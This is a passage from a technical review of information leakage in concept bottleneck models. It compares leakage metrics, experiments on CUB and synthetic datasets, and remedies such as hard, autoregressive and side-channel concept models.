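| TabularToy, strong correlation | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strong correlation | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strong correlation | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

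CTL's correlation was higher than OIS's on all eight datasets and statistically significant on each, while OIS's was significant on three. ICL outperformed OIS on only five of the eight, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores consistently outperform OIS.

On the skin lesions, even CTL has a correlation of only 0.49 with S_int, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The models differed mainly in λ and in the type of score, so the correlations are better evidence about leakage from weak concept supervision than about leakage from other causes.

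### Measuring all the concepts together

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage for the whole bottleneck as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together carry about the label once every true concept value is known. This equals H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c), and they estimate it with two classifiers. One predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other also uses the scores. The estimate is how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is than the first's.

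This measure can be zero when CTL is not. In the braking example, the "obstacle" score has a CTL of 0.62, but the two true concepts already determine whether to brake, so the scores can add no further information about braking and I(y; ĉ | c) is zero. It would also be zero for the 3dshapes model whose head failed on two thirds of the images. The measure counts only information from outside the concept list, whereas CTL also counts information that belongs to another concept on the list. Checking whether a variable called "obstacle" represents only obstacles therefore requires a measure for each concept, such as CTL.

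CTL can also be low when the joint measure is high. Suppose a model scores the cats and dogs from the last section, which all have fur and a tail. It gives each animal the same random base score, between 0.6 and 0.9, for both concepts, then adds 0.01 to "fur" for cats and to "tail" for dogs. Either score alone is almost useless for telling cats from dogs, and its CTL is about 0.03. But the higher score is always "fur" for cats and "tail" for dogs, so the joint measure gives a full bit.

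Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure with three types of classifier on synthetic data, in which they set the amount of leaked information to 30 different levels. The estimates fell as the true leakage fell in nearly all settings. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often produced negative estimates. True mutual information cannot be negative, but an estimate can be if the classifier does worse with the extra inputs than without them.

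They also state that hard concepts can leak, though less than soft ones, while Parisini and colleagues treat hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because Parisini and colleagues also require a hard CBM to be independently trained, which prevents its head from learning a code. But a binary score can still carry extra information through its errors. For example, if the "obstacle" score were 1 whenever the car should brake, it would be wrong in a quarter of cases and have a CTL of 0.62.

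*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure that doesn't require estimating information. It is the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. In the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts allowed 50% accuracy and the model reached 69%, so leakage by this measure is 19 percentage points. Like the joint measure, it is always zero when the true concepts determine the label.

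### What makes leakage grow

With CTL and ICL, Parisini and colleagues tested four suspected causes of leakage.

**Weak concept supervision.** As λ rose, leakage fell to a minimum that depended on the dataset and the type of score. Makonnen and colleagues saw the same downward trend with their own measure in a preliminary experiment on synthetic data. At very high values of λ (10, 20 and 50), only three of the five TabularToy models reached 90% label accuracy, and leakage in the 3dshapes models rose well above its minimum.

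**Concept scores with a wider range can leak more.** At low λ, models that used logits leaked about as much as models that used probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage less in the logit models, so they leaked more at higher λ.

**An incomplete concept set.** The researchers removed concepts from five datasets and trained CBMs with probabilities at low, medium and high λ. The last column gives the accuracy of a head trained on the true values of the remaining concepts. With the full concept sets, this accuracy was between 0.999 and 1.000.

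| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 of 3 | 0.786 |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 0.655 |
| CUB | 22 of 112 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K | 10 of 18 | 0.840 |

Leakage was higher with the reduced set in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and λ. At low λ, the models leaked enough to keep label accuracy about the same as with the full set, but label accuracy fell at high λ.

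Leakage can grow when a CBM's head is too simple for the task. Many CBMs use a linear head, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores, because people can read its weights. If the true rule is not linear, the concept predictor can compensate by computing part of the rule and encoding the result in the scores. To test this, Parisini and colleagues added products of concepts to the rules for the three synthetic datasets. The accuracy of a linear head trained on true concepts fell from 1.000 to between 0.687 and 0.859, and leakage rose in seven of nine combinations of dataset and λ. Strong concept supervision was generally not enough to offset the increase.

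The TabularToy result in this last test is less convincing. The published rule gives label 1 when c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2. A linear head can reproduce this rule exactly by checking whether c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ is at least 3, so the accuracy of 0.687 may mean that the head was poorly trained, not that it lacked capacity.

An incomplete concept set and an overly simple head produce the same symptoms, so a high leakage score does not show which of them caused it. Parisini and colleagues suggest training increasingly complex heads on the true concepts. If no head predicts the label well, the concept set is probably incomplete.

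Misleading patterns in the training data also cause leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of the images in a dSprites training set a background colour specific to their class. Tested on the original images, a CBM trained on this set predicted the concepts about as well as an ordinary CBM but struggled with the labels, although the concepts fully determine them. Its OIS and NIS were also higher. The researchers suspect that its concept scores encoded the background colour. They also found that OIS rose as they made the concept predictor smaller, but concept accuracy also fell, and OIS cannot distinguish lower accuracy from greater leakage.

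### When a low score is misleading

A model can have almost no leakage in its concept scores because it does not use them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a synthetic benchmark in which models sort cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. It reports CTL and ICL for four kinds of model, with one training run each, on an incomplete list of 12 concepts.

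| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together. Until someone intervenes on the concepts, it predicts the label from the image, not from the concepts. Predicting the label therefore doesn't require the concept scores to carry extra information about it, and their near-zero leakage is not evidence that the concepts explain the model's decisions.

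The ordinary CBM's head learned from true concept labels, so it could not have learned a code, but the scores still had a CTL of 0.052. CTL measures whether surplus information is present, and other tests are needed to establish whether the head uses it.

Researchers also have not agreed on the level at which leakage becomes harmful, so they mostly use the scores to compare models. For example, *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an average CTL of 0.157 for a collection of deliberately varied CBMs, compared with 0.184 for a baseline. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), on a form of acute lung failure, reports no material difference in CTL between its models.

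These measures also do not test which part of the image a score depends on. Raman and colleagues computed OIS and NIS for models that relied on the wrong image regions to different degrees. Because both measures compare scores only with true concept values, they indicated no impurity in any of the models.

A model can respond well to intervention and still leak. Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response as certain evidence of leakage, but a good response as weak evidence against it. Some concept embedding models, for instance, leak heavily and still have an S_int of zero.

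The original fur-and-tail code shows how this can happen even in an ordinary CBM. With both concepts corrected, the model's head can only guess, and a new head trained on the true values can also only guess. S_int is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though each score has a CTL of 1 and correcting "fur" alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

S_int cannot detect this kind of harm because it measures accuracy only after every concept is corrected. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that people will usually correct only a few concepts, since a model may have hundreds. They found that training a model to perform well with all concepts corrected does not reliably prevent harm when a person corrects only some of them.

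## Where does the accuracy of trained concept models come from

Concept models trained on the CUB bird dataset often classify the species correctly in more than 70% of test photographs. If they relied only on features a person would recognise, such as a striped chest or a curved beak, those features would have to be enough to reach that accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether they are, and then traced where the rest of the accuracy came from.

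### What the concept labels can support

CUB's species-level labels match its per-image labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, a worker saw a feature in the photograph that the species-level labels mark as absent. In the rest, the species-level labels include a feature that the worker did not see, often because a wing or leg was out of view. Bogani and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of bird identification by using only photographs that clearly showed every relevant body part, so that participants could check the model's concepts.

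A model that predicted exactly what the workers saw would therefore match the species-level labels about 82% of the time, but the CBM and the CEM in the audit matched them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that models this accurate must be predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. The 82% is not a strict limit, because some conflicts are workers' mistakes, which a model could avoid. But mistakes would have to account for most of the conflicts to explain the 95% match rate, and conflicts are almost as common among the labels that workers felt sure of.

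To estimate how much the concepts reveal about the species, the researchers trained classifiers on the per-image labels alone. The best one, a small neural network, identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Species-level labels would have been useless for this test, because each species has its own list of labels and a classifier could match the list to the species. The researchers treat the result as a rough reference rather than an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and a photograph can show more than a yes or no, such as how curved a beak is.

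### Information outside the scores

A model can beat this reference in two ways. Its label predictor, or head, may receive information that the concept scores do not contain. Or the head may use only the scores, but they may reflect general cues to the species instead of the features they are named after.

Saralajew and colleagues tested for the first by freezing each trained model and fitting a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the species from the concept scores. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, its answers probably depend on something besides the scores. They also fitted probes to the rounded scores and to the concept vectors that the CEM's label predictor receives. The table gives species accuracy.

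| Model and training labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – |
| CEM, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

The CEM was 7 points more accurate than the probe on the CEM's scores with species-level labels, and 15 points more accurate with per-image labels. The probe on the CEM's vectors closed most or all of the gap, so the missing information was in the vectors, where a person who inspects only the scores cannot see it.

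The CBM's gaps were smaller, at 3.6 and 1.0 points. Its label predictor receives only the scores, so these gaps can hardly come from information bypassing them. The researchers suggest that part of the gap may arise because they trained the label predictor together with the rest of the model but fitted the probe afterwards.

### Why a list of zeros and ones can still name the species

With species-level labels, rounding the scores hardly changed the probe's accuracy. Rounding removes codes that depend on small differences, such as 0.90 versus 0.95. But a hard concept vector for CUB has 112 bits, and telling 200 species apart takes fewer than eight, so the rounded scores could still encode the species.

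Suppose a rock hides a gull's tail. A model that recognises the gull from the rest of its body can still output 1 for "white tail", along with the other concept values listed for that species. Every score is 0 or 1 and matches its label, but together the scores encode only the species.

Saralajew and colleagues checked how closely a CEM's scores follow these lists. For each photograph, they rounded the scores and found the species whose list differed from the rounded scores in the fewest places. On average, the closest list differed in about four of the 112 places, and it belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time.

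Some leakage measures cannot detect this. The joint measure by Makonnen and colleagues, for instance, counts only information missing from the true concepts, and CUB's species-level labels fully determine the species. The surplus is visible in the CBM trained on per-image labels, whose rounded scores identified 52% of the species, compared with 37.5% for the true labels.

### Smaller patches, less species information

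The scores therefore contain cues to the species. To find out how the cues get there, Saralajew and colleagues examined four properties of standard designs: the network can use the whole photograph, all concepts share one set of features, the length of the feature vector affects the scores, and joint training lets the label loss change the scores.

The effect of length follows from how a standard CBM computes a score. It multiplies a feature vector g by a weight vector w for the concept, which gives

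w · g = ‖w‖ ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The angle shows how well the features match the concept, but a longer feature vector pushes many scores towards their extremes at once. In one CBM, the lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%.

For the main experiment, the researchers built a model that uses only the angle. At every location in the image, it computes separate features for each concept and compares them with a learned vector for that concept. The best match across all locations is the concept's score. The researchers trained the concept predictor on concept labels alone, then used a probe to predict the species from its scores.

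The experiment varied how much of each 224-by-224-pixel photograph a feature could depend on. In an ordinary ResNet50, a feature can depend on most or all of the photograph. In a BagNet, a related type of network, it can depend only on a square patch of fixed size.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of the image | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction (ResNet50) | up to 100% | 95.8% | 72.1% |
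| 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29 points, so most of the species information in the unrestricted scores seems to have come from context that a small patch does not show. The last two rows are harder to interpret because very small patches also miss the shapes and patterns that many concepts describe. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may have altered more than the patch size.

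The paper describes the 43% accuracy reached with 33-pixel patches as close to the 37% that the true per-image concepts support. The same design reached only 25% when trained on per-image labels, so the match with 37% is fairly loose.

Joint training put some of the species information back, raising the probe's accuracy to 55%, although each feature still depended on a small patch.

Giving each concept its own features did not by itself add species information. When the concepts shared one set of features, both concept accuracy and the probe's accuracy fell. The researchers attribute this to the angle-based scores, since one vector cannot point towards several different concepts.

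### How the bird's head came to stand for its wings and tail

A score restricted to one small patch of the photograph can still come from the wrong patch. This is easy to check because CUB records the position of the beak, belly, tail and other parts. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often the patch behind a score lay within about 34 pixels of the part that the concept describes.

| Part the concept describes | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
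|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the bird's head. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, so anything that identifies the species predicts all of them, and the head identifies it particularly well. A patch that shows a gull's face is good evidence for the label "grey wing" even if the wing is out of view, and a model that relies on the face can get as low a concept loss as one that finds the wing.

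Labeling each image separately weakened this shortcut, because a feature's label can then differ between two photographs of the same species. Tails and legs remained hard to locate, probably because they are small and lie at the edge of the bird. The test included only features that the model correctly reported as present, so it does not cover false positives.

The researchers also blurred the part that each concept describes and measured how far the score fell. In the patch-based model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by an average of 0.437, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. This model responded mainly to the bird's head. Blurring the head lowered head concepts' scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135.

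The blurring lowered the CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average. That is 0.017 more than blurring a random area did, and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part of the bird did. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the scores would have been almost no help in finding out why the prediction had changed.

Such scores should also be hard to correct, since the label predictor may have learned to treat the "grey wing" score as evidence from the bird's face. Saralajew and colleagues did not test interventions, so this remains a prediction.

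Earlier studies had found similar problems with other methods. In one photograph from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, removing the bird's head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%. In that study's location test, the named part fell inside a box around the most influential point in only 12% to 26% of cases for standard CBMs, depending on the network, and 10% to 28% for hard CBMs.

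Raman and colleagues masked parts of birds in the images given to an ordinary CBM. Its scores changed by 0.113 on average when they masked the relevant part and by 0.107 when they masked an unrelated one. A model could still predict the colour of a masked tail.

They also showed that correlated concepts are not the only cause. In artificial images where the shapes varied independently, deep networks reached perfect concept accuracy, but changes outside the relevant shape could still move a concept's score across almost its full range. The researchers searched for the most disruptive changes, so the result doesn't show how much a typical change would move a score.

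### Exchanging parts between models

Another test on CUB gave a more favourable result. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several CBMs on the same concepts and then paired the concept predictor of one with the label predictor of another. The new pair should work about as well as the originals if "grey wing" has the same meaning in both models, but worse if the two parts of a model have developed a private code, like the one for fur and tail, which another model's label predictor would decode incorrectly.

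They first tried this on simple computer-generated images of a single shape. Ten concepts described the shape's form, colour, size and position, and the task had five classes. They jointly trained five models, giving 20 swapped pairs, at each value of the concept-supervision weight λ.

| λ | Accuracy with own label predictor | Accuracy after swapping | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
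| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At λ = 0.01, the models still classified almost every image correctly, but the swapped pairs did no better than guessing among five classes. Accuracy varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, because a few pairs happened to have similar codes. The accuracy of the concept scores was also close to chance, so in this case an ordinary check of concept accuracy would have revealed the problem.

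On CUB, five joint models trained with λ = 1 averaged 70.7% accuracy with their own label predictors and 70.2% with swapped ones, a drop of 0.49 points. Different models' rounded concept scores agreed 95.7% of the time. The study did not repeat the test on CUB with weaker concept supervision, where a private code would be more likely.

This result is compatible with the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, although the following explanation is an inference that neither study tested. A swap shows whether two models use their scores in the same way, but not which part of the photograph the scores come from. If all five models had learned to infer wing colour from the bird's face, their scores would agree and swapping them would barely reduce accuracy. They could easily have learned the same proxy because they trained on the same labels. Those labels were almost certainly assigned per species,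 since the label predictors got about 99% of species right from the true concepts, far more than per-image labels would allow.

One example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez fits this explanation. Their five concept predictors disagreed sharply about a photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-dark bird that the model mistook for a shiny cowbird:

| Concept | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
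|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| All-purpose bill | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The scores for legs and bills rise and fall together from model to model, even though these are different parts of the bird. We would expect this if each model had guessed a species and filled in that species' features, but a single photograph is weak evidence.

Swapping can also miss a hidden code if both models have learned the same one. In an informal experiment on CUB's per-image labels, two jointly trained models started from the same pretrained network. Each label predictor worked well with the other model's scores, although the experimenter had expected each model to hide extra species information in its own way. The codes were much less compatible when the models used very different values of λ, or when the networks started from random weights.

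The CUB models in the swap study also started from a shared pretrained network, so their small drop could be due to a common code. However, a shared start does not guarantee a common code, because the models for the artificial shapes had the same pretrained start and still developed incompatible codes at low λ.

Separating real detection from a shared proxy requires images in which a bird lacks a feature typical of its species. *SUB* (2025) is a benchmark of such images, made by using an image generator to draw known species with one colour, shape or pattern replaced. A "yellow belly" score that depends on the belly should change when the belly changes colour, while a score that depends on the species should stay much the same.

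### When a vision-language model supplies the labels

Most datasets have no concept labels, so many newer CBMs get them from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. This model can estimate how well a phrase such as "red beak" fits a photograph, or answer whether the photograph shows a red beak. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares four models built this way with an ordinary CBM trained on the datasets' own labels, using the same concept lists for all of them.

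The quality of the machine-made labels varied greatly. On CUB, the model Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 against the standard labels. (False reports lower precision, and missed features lower recall.) On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the best labels came from LLaVA, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes, no model had a precision above 0.32, perhaps because its images differ from the models' training images.

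Debole and colleagues measured leakage with a score they call LEAK. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then add them one at a time, starting with the least correlated. At each step, they train one classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones. LEAK is the average advantage of the classifier trained on predicted concepts, with negative differences counted as zero and the score scaled to a maximum of 1.

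| Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels (ordinary CBM) | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA, yes-or-no answers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarity, used directly as scores | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarity, used to train a concept predictor | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Machine-made labels did not consistently raise or lower leakage. On CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, LLaVA provided the best labels, but the model trained on them leaked the most. Leakage was low for Grounding DINO on Shapes3d, but that model's answers were almost random and its scores contained little information of any kind, so the low value is not a success.

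The near-zero LEAK values on CUB are also misleading. The model trained on CLIP similarities predicted species about as well as the ordinary CBM, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69, but its concept AUC was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the CBM. LEAK measures only the information that predicted concepts add to the true ones, and CUB's standard labels already contain so much information about the species that the predictions can add little. The AUC figures are best read as a ranking, since guessing should give 0.5 and several models scored far below that.

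Models that learn from CLIP similarities, often called label-free CBMs, also tend to use the wrong parts of an image. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the region that each concept describes. The label-free CBMs' concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value, according to Saralajew and colleagues.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep a pretrained network unchanged and learn only to convert its features into concept scores. When they replaced the named concepts with the same number of random directions, accuracy was only slightly lower on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

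They show mathematically how this can happen. If the network's features vary in only m independent directions, m or more random scores give enough equations to solve for the original features, provided the function that produces the scores is reversible. The label predictor can then in effect undo the concept layer and classify the image as the original network would have. Mahinpei and colleagues had seen the same effect with random concepts for digits.

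Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested the concept scores with a second label predictor, which applied the correct rule for assigning classes based on true concepts. They used artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures, divided into 36 classes.

| Concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with learned label predictor | Accuracy with correct rule |
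|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels, but on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every model classified almost all the images correctly with its learned label predictor, whether or not its concepts were right. With the correct rule in place of that predictor, the Grounding DINO model scored 4%, compared with the 3% expected from guessing. Its concept accuracy was 85% even though it often failed to detect concepts that were present, because most concepts are absent from any one image and each correctly predicted absence counts toward accuracy.

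Random label errors did little harm because they largely cancel out in training, but systematic errors don't. If a vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it detects water, a concept predictor trained on its labels can learn to detect water and label it "boat" too.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose detecting this by measuring how strongly the label errors correlate with the network's features. However, the average correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), whose concepts worked worst with the correct rule, so the correlation alone is a poor guide to which labels are safe to use. They also distinguish such errors from leakage. A "boat" score that detects water represents the wrong thing, whether or not it contains extra information about the label.

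## Can leakage be designed out?

The most direct remedy is to round each concept score to zero or one before passing it to the head. Rounding erases any code that depends on small differences between scores, such as the one for fur and tail, but it also tends to lower label accuracy. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues tried to recover that accuracy, tracing the loss to incomplete concept lists and to concept predictors that treat each concept separately.

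### Hard concepts that depend on one another

Their hard models turn probabilities into zeros and ones by sampling. For each input, the model draws 200 lists of concept values, runs the head on each list and averages the results.

Sampling goes wrong when the concept predictor treats related concepts as independent. Suppose an unclear photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the sampled lists will contain both fur and scales, and another quarter neither. The head learned from true concept values, so it has never received such lists.

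An autoregressive concept predictor avoids this by choosing the concepts in order and using the earlier choices as inputs for the later ones:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

If a sampled list already includes fur, the probability of scales drops to nearly zero. Interventions use the same dependence. When a person sets "scales" to 1, the model weights each sampled list by the probability it would have given scales in that list. Lists with fur get almost no weight, so correcting a later concept also corrects an earlier one.

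Havasi and colleagues tested this on CUB and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as three for severe low blood pressure and one for a mild fever. The researchers defined 22 concepts of this kind themselves. The concept lists for both datasets were complete.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: label right | CUB: all concepts right | CUB: label right |
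|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Concept accuracy here means getting every concept right, which is much stricter than the usual average. A model that got each of the 112 bird concepts right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right only about 3% of the time.

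The joint model with λ = 0.01 identified the species correctly 82.1% of the time, even though it almost never predicted all of a bird's concepts correctly. The autoregressive model came within half a percentage point of that accuracy using only hard concepts.

Leakage can't explain all the differences on CUB, though. The soft independent model and the plain hard model train their concept predictors on the same loss, without species labels, but concept accuracy is 48.1% for the soft model and 68.0% for the hard one. Training time is a likelier cause, since the hard model trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data) and the soft one for 60. The hard models also had a more flexible head on CUB.

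The autoregressive model's two CUB figures are almost equal, possibly because all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels. A predictor that learns which labels occur together is in effect learning those lists, so getting all 112 concepts right is nearly the same task as naming the species.

The intervention results favour hard concepts more clearly. As the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse, and they still made mistakes even when every concept was correct. The hard models and the soft independent model improved, and the autoregressive model did best on both datasets.

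It was also slow to train. Based on the reported times, training took about 58 minutes on the hospital data, compared with 8 minutes for a soft model, and about 4.6 hours on CUB, compared with 53 minutes. Makonnen and colleagues describe a 2024 successor that avoids the slow step-by-step structure by learning a joint distribution over the concepts' logits.

### A separate path for what the list leaves out

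Better hard concepts cannot supply information that is missing from the concept list, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of extra yes-or-no variables that have no names or concept labels. The model learns these variables from the label loss and passes them to the head along with the named concepts. The hospital model had 20 of them and the bird model had 100.

Mahinpei and colleagues had found that adding an unlabelled score did not stop soft concepts from leaking. The side-channel model's named concepts are hard, so they can carry much less extra information, even if training would reward it.

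A user can also switch the side channel off. A small network then guesses the values of the extra variables from the named concepts alone, so the head receives no further information from the image. Comparing predictions with the channel on and off gives an estimate of the completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score is the information that the true concepts carry about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the input together carry about it. A score of 1 means that the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide.

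In the earlier driving example, suppose "obstacle" is the only concept on the list and the camera image also shows the traffic light. The concept provides 0.31 bits of information about braking, while the image provides all 0.81 bits, so C is 0.31/0.81, or 0.38. The remaining 0.50 bits must reach the head by another path, or the model will make mistakes.

Havasi and colleagues trained models on partial concept lists to test this. The hard model was about as accurate as a jointly trained soft model with the side channel on, and did as well as a hard model without a side channel when it was off. Completeness rose towards 1 as they added concepts. On CUB it reached 1 before the accuracy of predictions made from the true concepts peaked, because some labels describe features not visible in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly.

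Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel might carry the label itself and make interventions useless. Havasi and colleagues found that interventions worked about as well with a side channel as with the full concept list, except on CUB when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

The side channel moves the missing information out of the named concepts, but the model still uses it. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that part of each prediction then no longer depends on concepts people can understand. The objection is fair, although a user can at least measure how much the model relies on the channel and turn it off.

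### Do hard concepts leak?

Parisini and colleagues say that hard CBMs cannot leak, by definition, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may always be a problem, whatever form the concepts take. Their evidence is the experiment with random concepts for digits, in which they also trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the hard values.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
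|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A hundred meaningless yes-or-no values therefore predict odd or even correctly 78% of the time. But the hard values here appear to be the concepts' true values, so they contain no information beyond the truth about each concept and have zero leakage by the definition that Parisini and colleagues use.

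The two groups define leakage differently. For Parisini and colleagues, it is the information a score carries beyond the concept's true value. Mahinpei and colleagues also use the word for information that nobody would expect the concepts to carry, given what they mean. In the same paper, they measure leakage as the gap between accuracy with soft concepts and accuracy with hard ones, which counts hard concepts as having no leakage. By that measure, the hundred random concepts leak 14 percentage points when soft and none when hard.

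In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use the broader meaning of leakage, which includes cases where irrelevant hard concepts help to identify the class. This is a problem for anyone who reads the concepts as an explanation, but it calls for a better concept list, since rounding can't solve it.

In the narrower sense, the evidence supports hard concepts. Lockhart and colleagues ran a version of the odd-or-even test with all ten digits and two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". The true concepts determine the answer for those two digits, but a model can only guess for the other eight, so the best possible accuracy without leakage is about 60%. Hard concepts gave 59.6% and soft ones 64.2%.

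"By definition" is still too strong, because errors in the predicted hard values can carry extra information, even if the head never learns to use it.

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report that Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage from hard concepts than from soft ones. The original results show the opposite, with soft scores giving higher accuracy at every number of concepts.

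Whether a hard model leaks also depends on how it produces its answer. In the earlier driving example, the "obstacle" probability is 0.02 on an empty motorway and 0.20 at a busy junction with nothing in the way. Rounding turns both into 0, so the head receives the same value in each scene. A model that averages over 200 samples, as Havasi and colleagues' does, will include an obstacle in about 4 samples on the motorway and 40 at the junction. If the head brakes for obstacles, the averaged probability of braking is about 0.02 on the motorway and 0.20 at the junction, so the difference still affects the output.

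The head receives only zeros and ones in each sample, and it was trained on true values, so it cannot have learned a private code. But the final output still depends on the probabilities, including any information they carry about junctions.

### Averaging votes and rejecting strange inputs

Lockhart and colleagues wanted to keep the uncertainty that makes a soft score useful, without the leakage. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units in the network while it makes a prediction. The model repeats the prediction many times, rounds each result to 0 or 1, and passes the share of 1s to the head.

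In the four-cluster task, where the concept carries no information about the label, averaging the rounded probabilities kept accuracy at 49.7%. Averaging the unrounded probabilities gave 83.7%, so the rounding was essential. In another task, the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two classes, so uncertainty about the concept was a good predictor of the class. Accuracy there was 51.9% with ordinary hard concepts and 95.2% with the averaged rounded probabilities.

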